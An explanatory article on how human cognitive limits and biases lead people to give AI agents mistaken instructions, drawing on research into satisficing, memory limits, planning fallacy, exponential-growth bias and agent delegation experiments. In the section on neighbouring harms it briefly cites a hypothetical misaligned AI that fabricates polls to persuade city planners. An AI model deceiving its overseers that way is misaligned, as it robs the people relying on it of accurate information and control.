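# How human cognitive limits and biases cause harm when people direct AI systems

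## How can an AI do exactly what it is told and still cause harm?

An AI agent is a computer program that acts on a person's instructions over many steps, which may include searching the web, running code, sending messages or spending money. Most agents today run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose instructions it follows.

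An AI agent can cause harm even when it works as it should and its principal, the person directing it, means well. The principal may be in a hurry, believe something false, or ask for something that will not bring the result they hope for, and the agent carries out the request. A large part of the research on the dangers of these systems deals with agents that malfunction or pursue aims nobody gave them, and another large part with people who use them to do harm on purpose. Principal error is a sincere mistake by the principal in a belief, a goal, an instruction or an approval, made without any wish to cause the harm that results. Faithful execution means that the agent does what the instruction says and what the principal meant by it at the time. When an agent faithfully executes a principal's error, following the instruction even more accurately would have caused the same harm.

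This worry is much older than AI agents. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) described machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He warned that anyone using such a machine should make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

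Wiener illustrated this with two examples, a ghost story and a factory. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment from the company whose machinery has just killed his son. In the second example, the owner of a bottle factory has it programmed for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener attributed both disasters to incomplete communication of a purpose between two parties foreign to each other. That explains the talisman, which grants the wish as worded but not as meant, but it fits the factory less well. The owner misjudged how many bottles people would buy. The order for "maximum productivity" may have been sincere, and a human foreman who understood it perfectly would have filled the same warehouse.

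### From a person's interests to the outcome

Several steps lie between what is good for a person and what an agent ends up doing:

interests → beliefs → goal → instruction → execution → review → outcome

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents back to the people who run them, mentions the case of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's data service and degrades it for everyone else. Suppose the agent belongs to a shopkeeper, whose interests include staying in business and on decent terms with suppliers. The shopkeeper believes that rivals change their prices from second to second, forms the goal of never working from a stale price, and tells the agent to refresh a thousand products every second. The agent does exactly that, sending 3.6 million queries an hour. The shopkeeper glances at the screen, sees fresh prices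 and leaves it running, while the data service becomes very slow for its other customers.

The person directing the AI can make a mistake at four places in this chain. The shopkeeper's belief may be false, since most shops do not change their prices every second. The goal may be poor even if all the shopkeeper's beliefs are true, if the shopkeeper has come to want fresh prices for their own sake. The instruction may contain a slip, with "second" where the shopkeeper meant "hour". The shopkeeper may also approve the result carelessly, because a screen full of fresh prices does not show the load on somebody else's machines. People can misjudge their own interests, but the interests themselves are not errors. Errors in execution are the agent's. The outcome also depends on luck, so a bad outcome does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

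Where an error occurs in the chain affects who can catch it. A principal who reviews a result compares it with the goal, so they will often notice a typing slip or a misreading by the agent, but rarely a false belief behind the goal, because they still hold that belief.

AI systems also filter out few bad instructions before carrying them out. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations. It is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. In current AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions define this zone, and a model complies with any request that triggers no hard violation. An order to refresh prices every second triggers none, so the model complies. They also draw on a finding from aviation and medicine that experienced people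 overestimate what a junior knows and so leave things out of their requests. Someone who assumes that an agent knows about the data service's other customers is making much the same mistake.

### What "exactly as instructed" can mean

Every instruction needs interpreting, even a very short one. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, so offering only one may be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content, so adding it would probably be too liberal.

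The phrase "it did what I told it" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow, four of which matter most here.

The simplest way an AI can do what it is told and still cause harm is by following the instruction too literally. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants agents that follow instructions in an extremely literal way. His example is an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Its developers trained it to maximise its score, and it circled endlessly, collecting points and never finishing the race. Five years later, *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) used the same example to make the same point.

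The next candidate is the expressed intention, which is what the person giving the order meant by it. Understanding this intention takes a good deal of knowledge about language, customs and institutions, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on it. He adds that understanding it would not be enough, because an intention expressed with perfect clarity may still be "irrational or misinformed".

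Beyond it lies the informed preference: what the person would want if they were rational and had the facts. And beyond that lies the person's interest, what is good for them objectively speaking, which on most accounts includes things like health, security and social relationships. (Gabriel's other two candidates are the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, and moral values.)

An AI executes an instruction faithfully when it does what the person said and what they meant. The result may still not be what they would want if they were better informed, or what is good for them. By this definition, the CoastRunners agent did not execute its task faithfully, since its developers wanted it to race. King Midas is a harder case. He asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and Gabriel tells the story as a warning about excessive literalism, in which Midas gets what he asked for but not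 what he really wanted. But Midas seems to have meant what he said, without considering that his food would turn to gold too. On that reading, the wish was carried out faithfully and the mistake was his own.

Gabriel's layers also show the limits of principal error. A principal who words an order badly creates a gap between instruction and intention, and one who believes something false or reasons badly creates a gap between intention and informed preference. Both are principal errors, but not everything that is bad for people is one. Gabriel notes, with reference to Hume, that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal. That includes goals that harm the person who holds them. Someone who understands exactly how a choice will harm them and makes it anyway has made no error, even if their doctor would object.

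Nobody can observe an informed preference. Gabriel points out that working out what a person would want means correcting the preferences we actually see, which requires judgments that the data do not supply. Later regret is some evidence of a mistake, but people also regret sensible bets that they lose. Relying on what people usually choose does not help either. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or "adaptive", which means that people limit their wants to what they think they can get. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the point about instructions, intentions and preferences.

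Developers who write rules for real systems have to settle on some mixture. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, and "background desiderata", which are standards the user takes for granted and might not mention even when asked. They also ask it to consider the user's wellbeing and autonomy. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. An agent that follows this guidance will sometimes point out a mistake and then carry it out.

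### The cheapest flight to Washington

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests whether people convey their preferences better in writing or through their choices. It begins with a traveller who asks an agent to buy "the cheapest flight from Melbourne, Australia to Washington, D.C." The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. Ellis and Huang see this as a new version of an old problem in economics. When one party acts for another, trouble usually comes from the agent having preferences of its own, but here it comes from the person being unable to spell out theirs.

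As it stands, the example leaves open who went wrong. Make the layover thirty hours and add some detail, and the fault moves around.

Suppose first that the traveller mentioned earlier in the same conversation that they cannot sleep in airports, and the agent still books the thirty-hour option because it is the cheapest. The agent has followed the literal instruction but missed what the traveller meant, which any attentive reader could have worked out. The traveller made no real mistake. Even without the earlier remark, a bearable journey is plausibly a background desideratum, since most people would balk at thirty hours. Current models have enough information about people to anticipate this, so the agent should ask before it pays.

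The agent might instead book a seven-hour layover for a traveller with a bad back, who had a three-hour limit in mind but did not mention it. Many bargain hunters would accept seven hours, and nothing in the order or its context hints at the bad back. This is underspecification, an instruction that leaves open something the principal cares about. The error is the traveller's, but strictly speaking the execution was not faithful either, because the agent did not do what the traveller meant and could not have done so without asking. Principal error therefore does not always come with faithful execution.

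In the last version, the layover is thirty hours again. The agent tells the traveller this, adds that the cheapest fare allows no refund, and asks whether to go ahead. The traveller thinks it over and tells the agent to buy the ticket, saying they will sleep on a bench as they did at twenty. By the second night they have not slept, so they pay for a hotel room that costs more than the fare saved, and they land in Washington ill. The agent followed both the wording and the meaning of the order, but the traveller would have wanted something else if they had judged more accurately what they could put up with. The agent's question did not help, because the traveller answered it from the same false belief that had led to the order.

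In all three versions, the harm depends on the ticket being non-refundable. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should determine how people delegate it. With free cancellation, the traveller could have reconsidered the next morning, and the false belief would have done no harm.

### Principal error and its neighbours

Other kinds of harm can look the same from the outside, so a short test for each is useful. The same event can involve more than one kind of harm.

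| Kind of harm | Test |
|---|---|
| Principal error | Did the principal, wishing no harm, believe, want, say or approve something that better information or reasoning would have changed? |
| Misuse | Did the person who gave the order intend the harm? |
| Misalignment | Did the AI system pursue an aim, or knowingly take an action, that its developer or principal did not intend? |
| The AI's own mistake | Would a competent agent with the same instruction and the same information have acted differently? |
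| Automation bias | Did a person accept a wrong output from the machine without enough checking? |

Misuse differs from principal error in that the person directing the AI intends harm, and writers on AI risk have paid far more attention to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, observe that a fully aligned system will work towards bad outcomes if the people in charge have "thoughtless or even malicious goals", but they base their argument about catastrophe on the malicious ones.

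Misalignment can be hard to tell apart from obedience to a mistaken instruction, because the result may be the same. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine a misaligned AI system that helps plan a new city. It chooses one layout for every neighbourhood, knowing that most people would dislike it, and fabricates polls to persuade the planners. But the planners might have asked for identical neighbourhoods themselves, mistakenly believing that residents would enjoy them, and an obedient system would then have designed the same city.

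Shah and colleagues' example of an AI's own mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not realise the line needs maintenance. By the test above, the mistake was the agent's if the maintenance log showed the fault and the agent overlooked it. But if the operator had sincerely assured the agent that the line was sound, a competent agent would have done the same, so the error was the operator's. Shah and colleagues define their category more broadly, to include any harm the AI did not know it would cause.

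Of the related problems, automation bias is the easiest to confuse with principal error, because in both a well-meaning person gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so the figures measure how doctors respond to supposed AI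 advice and are weak evidence about any real tool.

All of this damage depended on the 12 wrong suggestions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, likewise counted automation bias only when a participant switched to an incorrect AI recommendation. The safety report's account is a little broader and includes people who overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. In both accounts, the person's trust can do harm only if the machine gets something wrong. Principal error can cause harm even when the machine gets nothing wrong, as in the last version of the flight, where everything the agent told the traveller was true.

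An AI's error and a person's error can occur together at the review stage, because approving a wrong output is itself a mistake. If an agent reports that a ticket is refundable when it is not, and the traveller pays without opening the fare conditions, both have made a mistake.

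## Which human limits are regular enough to predict?

A principal's mistakes are easier to guard against if you know roughly where they will occur. Psychologists and economists have studied human error since the 1950s, mostly in settings unrelated to AI, and some of the errors they found recur often. The most basic limit is on computation, since nobody has time to work out the consequences of everything they might ask for.

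### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described a way of choosing now known as satisficing, in which people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, look at the options one by one, and take the first satisfactory one. Traditional economic theory assumed instead that a decision-maker knows the options, can rank every outcome and picks the best, but Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. A house seller who satisfices might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers more, without waiting for a possible offer of $25,000. Simon suggested that people raise this threshold when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are scarce.

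Settling for a good enough option can greatly shorten a search. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. When he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions. But a player who searches this way never finds out whether a better move was available.

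Bounded rationality is the usual name for decision-making by someone with limited time, memory, attention and computing power. Simon did not use the term in his 1955 paper. It first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

A great many shortcuts are good enough in Simon's sense. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, narrow the field by assuming that the mind tends towards the shortcut with the best expected result after subtracting the cost of thinking:

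h* = the strategy h that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost]

Here h is any strategy the person's brain can run, u(result) is the value of the judgment or decision it leads to, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. People do not solve this equation before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, development and learning have already solved it for most everyday decisions, and that the solution is often a simple rule of thumb.

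Suppose a manager checks documents drafted by an AI agent. If she skims a document, she spends one minute and misses a serious error 10% of the time. If she reads it carefully, she spends 20 minutes and misses one 1% of the time. A missed error takes 30 minutes to fix in an internal memo and 1,000 minutes in a contract. The expected total time is the time spent checking plus the chance of missing an error times the time needed to fix it.

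| Expected cost in minutes | Skimming | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 1 + 0.10 × 30 = 4 | 20 + 0.01 × 30 = 20.3 |
| Contract | 1 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 101 | 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 30 |

Skimming makes sense for memos but not for contracts. Skimming and careful reading work equally well when a missed error wastes about 211 minutes. Even without any quirk of reasoning, the manager can go wrong by skimming a hundred memos and then continuing to skim when the first contract arrives.

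There is some evidence that people adjust their thinking to the stakes. They often seem to decide after imagining only one or a few outcomes, as Vul and colleagues observed in *One and done*. Lieder and Griffiths report that imagining a single outcome is enough to get the highest reward per hour over many decisions, provided that acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Higher stakes justify more thought, and people do choose the better option more consistently in experiments with larger money prizes. On this model, an agent that makes acting almost instantaneous would encourage people to think very little, unless they noticed that the stakes had risen too.

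How closely people follow the formula in general is an open question. In one line of work on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but they matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

### What people can hold in mind and notice

In 1956 George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds roughly seven items, and this was the standard figure for a long time. Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of later data in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and found an average of about four "chunks". A chunk is anything a person remembers as one unit, such as a familiar abbreviation. The review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports a limit of four plus or minus one, with the contents lasting only 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them.

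Researchers still disagree about what happens beyond the limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views. One is that memory has a fixed number of slots, so some items are lost when there are too many. The other is that all items share one pool of resources, so each becomes vaguer as more are added. On either view, someone who dictates an instruction with eight conditions from memory will probably lose or blur a few of them. Writing the conditions down prevents this, but the writer still has to work out how they affect one another.

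People also overlook things in plain view. In the best-known demonstration, viewers of a video count how often a group in white shirts pass a ball, and about half of them fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) mentions a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard.

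Experienced radiologists did no better in an experiment described in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Twenty-four of them searched lung scans for nodules, and the last scan contained the image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. A person checking an agent's report for wrong prices may similarly miss the agent's statement that it also emailed every supplier.

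Hults and colleagues warn against attributing every medical oversight to this effect. They reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most studies leave other explanations open, such as that participants half expected the object they missed. They also report that standard tests of cognitive ability barely predict who will notice something truly unexpected, so choosing reviewers who score well on them may achieve little. Experience seems to have helped the police officers, but the evidence on experts in other fields is mixed.

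### Five biases that affect orders

A cognitive bias is a tendency to misjudge in a predictable direction. Each of the five below can distort an instruction before any agent receives it, and the quality of the evidence for them varies.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, which he said did or did not fit. The rule was "increasing numbers". Many students guessed something narrower, such as "going up by two", and tried triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules and so couldn't show that the guess was wrong. Only six students announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one. Later experiments with the same puzzle have found similar behaviour, but researchers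 disagree about what it means. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that trying cases one expects to fit is often an efficient way to test a guess, and that it fails here because the true rule is much broader than the guess. The shopkeeper with the price-monitoring agent does something similar by checking that the prices are fresh but never whether rivals really change them every second.

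The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that similar projects have usually run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses and asked when they would submit them. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true gap was wider. Fewer than 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. Students who expected to take longer generally did, so the predictions were still informative.

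Other researchers have found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*. But *Self-regulation of time* notes that the literature disagrees on whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. A study of 759 operations by Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, suggests one reason for the disagreement. Nine surgeons underestimated the total time in the operating room by 17.3%, but not the time they would spend operating. They may have judged their own familiar part of the job more accurately than the work around it. Someone who hands a whole project to an agent has to estimate the surrounding work too.

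Overconfidence means being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. Buehler and colleagues also asked their students when they would finish "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could". Almost everyone should meet a sound worst-case date, but only 48.7% of the students finished by theirs. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that people with money at stake strongly overestimated the accuracy of their intuitive judgments.

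Whether overconfidence replicates depends on how it is defined. Don Moore and Paul Healy showed in 2008 that people overestimate their scores on hard tests but tend to underestimate them on easy ones. Excessive certainty that one's answer is right, the kind seen in the worst-case dates, is the most persistent form. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce an earlier finding that students overcame both biases by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam, which casts doubt on that remedy but not on the biases.

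People also underestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, in March 2020. One group guessed, without a calculator, how many infections a country would have after 30 days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. A second group was given the same growth expressed as doubling every three days, and its median guess was 256,000. Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. In the group given the percentage, 83% thought that most others would guess too low, and 90% guessed too low themselves.

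The finding that people underestimate exponential growth has replicated well. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* underestimated five days of real growth by 45.7%. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also guessed too low overall, though they came close to the truth in some conditions with a logarithmic scale. The classic experiment from the 1970s has a weaker reputation, and Hamann (2022) treats it as a case study in flawed research in *On getting it right by being wrong*, but the newer experiments collected their own data and do not depend on it. The bias matters for any instruction whose effects multiply. If a principal has an agent invite three people to an event, and every guest invites three more as asked, the tenth round alone will produce 59,049 invitations.

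A related weakness is insensitivity to scale. People respond to the kind of thing at stake and hardly at all to how much of it there is. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire had also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which makes them sound much alike. Richard Carson's 1997 review of the field found that most surveys that tested for a response to scale had detected one. The claim that people ignore scale completely has therefore not held up well, although the amounts they offer usually rise far less than proportionally. The shopkeeper who ordered a refresh every second instead of every hour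 changed one word and multiplied the traffic by 3,600.

### Bias and noise

All five biases skew judgment in a known direction. Human judgment also varies for no good reason. The same person may answer the same question differently on different days, and two equally qualified people may disagree. This unwanted variation is called noise, and it has no consistent direction.

Suppose someone plans two similar jobs, and one takes seven days longer than planned while the other takes one day less. The average error is three days, which is the bias. The two errors lie four days above and four days below that average, so the noise, measured as a standard deviation, is four. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives (49 + 1) / 2 = 25, which is also 3² + 4². The same relation holds for any set of errors:

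mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the average squared deviation from the bias. Each error is the bias plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero, so the terms that multiply bias by deviation cancel when the squared errors are averaged.

The published test statistics for the thesis predictions imply that the students' best guesses had a bias of 21.6 days and noise of about 36 days, so noise accounted for nearly three-quarters of the mean squared error. The worst-case dates had a bias of 6.9 days and noise of about 38 days. Switching to them would have removed most of the bias but reduced the mean squared error by only about a seventh. Some of this noise reflects luck in how the work went, which no forecaster could have predicted.

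A supervisor who knows the bias can correct for it, in this case by adding three weeks to every date. Noise in a single estimate can't be corrected this way, though averaging several independent estimates reduces it. But agents usually act on each order separately. If one manager orders 50 chairs too many and another orders 50 too few, the errors average to zero, but one office is still crowded and the other doesn't have enough seats.

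### When a bias is a sensible habit

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that many so-called biases are sensible responses to the environments people live in. Laboratory puzzles can make these habits look foolish by removing the conditions in which they work. Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. They list confirmation bias among the errors that make more sense given what people are used to and what they are trying to do, and they cite Gigerenzer's work on simple rules that outperform procedures using far more data and computation.

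The formula for mean squared error, bias squared plus noise squared, helps explain how a simple rule can be more accurate than an elaborate method. A rule that ignores most of the evidence will have some bias, but its answers are steady. If its bias is 3 and its noise is 1, its mean squared error is 10. A more elaborate method might have no bias but give answers that vary with quirks in the data. If its noise is 4, its mean squared error is 16.

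Some of the experiments above support Gigerenzer. Wason's students tested their guesses in a way that often works but does not work on his puzzle. The Swiss students' median guess rose seventeenfold when they read a doubling time instead of a percentage, so the form of the question caused much of their error. But 67% of the students who read the doubling time still guessed too low.

The main reply to Gigerenzer is that a rule suited to familiar settings can fail in new ones. Lieder and Griffiths allow for this in a second version of their formula, which defines the best strategy relative to what experience and evolution have taught the person about the world so far. Most people have learned to direct other people, not fast and literal agents. Someone who tells a human assistant to "keep checking the prices" can expect the assistant to look a few times a day, get bored, and ask whether it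 is necessary. The short instruction works because of the assistant's limits. An agent that takes the same words literally may check every second until somebody stops it.

Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful about human habits. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which is mainly about the military, they argue that people with trained intuition and good practical judgment can use AI systems responsibly without fully understanding how they work. They add that users need some minimum knowledge of what the system does, and experience with human assistants does not supply it. People can also learn from their mistakes with agents, but only if they find out about them, and the shopkeeper did not.

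## What goes wrong when people write instructions and goals for AI?

An AI agent knows only what a person has told it and what it can infer. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can get a person's preferences wrong. The person may be unable to state them fully or consistently, or the agent may misread what the person did state. Shahidi and colleagues expect preferences to be harder to convey when people care about more things at once. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can say so in one sentence. A home buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout, age of the house and resale value, and would struggle to say how much of one they would trade for another.

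Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how easily people can leave something obvious out of their instructions. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them again. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his taste well, but presumably nobody had told it that he didn't need a second one.

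### Written instructions compared with choices

Ellis and Huang measured how well people put their preferences into writing. In early 2026, they asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing, could look back at their own choices, and could win money through the agent's decisions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents.

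For each person, Ellis and Huang set up one agent that saw the first 13 choices and another that saw only the written instructions. All the agents in this table ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

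The gap between 71% with written instructions and 74% with choices is less than half a question out of 13. But an agent given no information about the person already got 65% right, since many people choose alike, so the instructions added six percentage points and the choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they did not come from the easy questions, which nearly everyone answers the same way.

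The choices had the biggest advantage among people who often made Allais-type choices, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and takes the $30. The same person then gets to choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and goes for the $40. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. (These probabilities come from the experiment, but the dollar amounts are only for illustration.) In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a lottery is worth the value of each prize times its probability. If u stands for the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth zero, the first choice implies

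u($30) > 0.8 × u($40)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40), so the person should have preferred the $30 again.

The first set of choices gave each participant four chances to make this kind of reversal or its opposite. A quarter of participants made neither, and for them the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent with written instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and that of the agent with the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make such choices have more complicated preferences, which their choices reflect automatically but which they would have to spell out in a prompt. In the example, an agent told "I play it safe" would get the first choice right but the second wrong.

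If the reversal is a mistake, though, an agent that predicts it correctly will repeat it.

Claude, given the same information and guidance as the participants, wrote instructions that did about as well as the raw choices they summarised, so English itself was not the obstacle. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' instructions. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". The choice of AI writer also mattered, as instructions by GPT-5.4, tested with GPT-5.4 agents, predicted only 71%.

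Participants also chose which of their two agents would act for them. When one agent was more accurate, 56% of participants picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. Small differences between agents are hard to predict, but participants also greatly overestimated the differences. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar mismatch in bargaining games, where its 243 participants preferred an AI that advised them, although groups earned most when they could let the AI act for them.

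### One goal, many prompts

In the lottery experiment, everyone wanted something different, so unusual tastes and poor writing are hard to tell apart. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra avoided this problem by giving everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote instructions for two AI agents, one buying and one selling a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between split a gain of $4,000. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Participants earned more when their agents captured more of the $4,000. They all had the same information, saw examples of good and bad instructions, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

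*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that results varied, if anything, more when AI agents did the bargaining than when people bargained with each other directly, even though the agents had the same goal and underlying model. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* puts the variance 16.5% higher and says that even splits fell from about 35% of deals to 14%. These figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand and eLLMo, which sells simulated shoppers, has an interest in showing that prompts matter.

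The writers' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in results. The agents never learned who had written their instructions, so those characteristics could only have affected the results through the text. A numerical representation of the text explained 63%, which suggests that much of what made instructions good or bad was largely unrelated to the traits the researchers measured. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency". This ability is not just bargaining skill, since some patterns reversed. According to eLLMo, women got worse prices than men when selling in person, but their selling agents got better ones. Better models made little difference.

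Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that prompt strategy was a central influence on the results of the 182,812 negotiations. All the participants had been told to get as much as they could, so those whose instructions did poorly fell short of a goal they had accepted. A wide spread in results does not by itself prove that people made mistakes, because one side's loss in a bargain is the other side's gain. A failed negotiation is a clearer loss, since both sides go without, and MIT Sloan reports that agents with aggressive instructions ended in deadlock more often.

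Anthropic's office market provides contrary evidence. Employees who asked for hard bargaining did not sell significantly more, sell at higher prices or buy for less, once the analysis allowed for their asking prices. Those sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for almost all of the difference. The model mattered more than the request for hard bargaining. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $3.64 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the median price in the market was $12.

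One possible reason for the disagreement is that Claude interviewed the employees and Anthropic built the agents' instructions from their answers, which would have evened out differences in how well people write. Another is that the traders were colleagues swapping household items, and some wanted their agents to be nice. An asking price is also an instruction, and the prices people chose did have an effect in this market, even though the tone they chose had little.

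### What patients leave out

People who ask a chatbot about their health have to give it facts as well as say what they want, and they may not know which facts matter. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

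When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of the conversations. So about half of the drop happened before the chatbot had given a useful answer, and the other half happened afterwards, when people had a relevant condition on the screen but did not include it in their own answer.

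Users and models both contributed to the failures. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. This is ordinary underspecification, which a doctor deals with by asking questions. The models caused other failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

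The models were also much worse at recommending what to do than at identifying what was wrong. Even with the full description, they recommended the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so users who chose badly were not always to blame. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a script, and people who are actually in pain may describe it differently.

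### Goals that leave the method unsaid

Sometimes people leave things out because they would rather not write them down. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants report ten die rolls that nobody else could see. Each reported roll earned its value in cents, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

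| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Choosing one of three sets of training data | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same as those in the first experiment.

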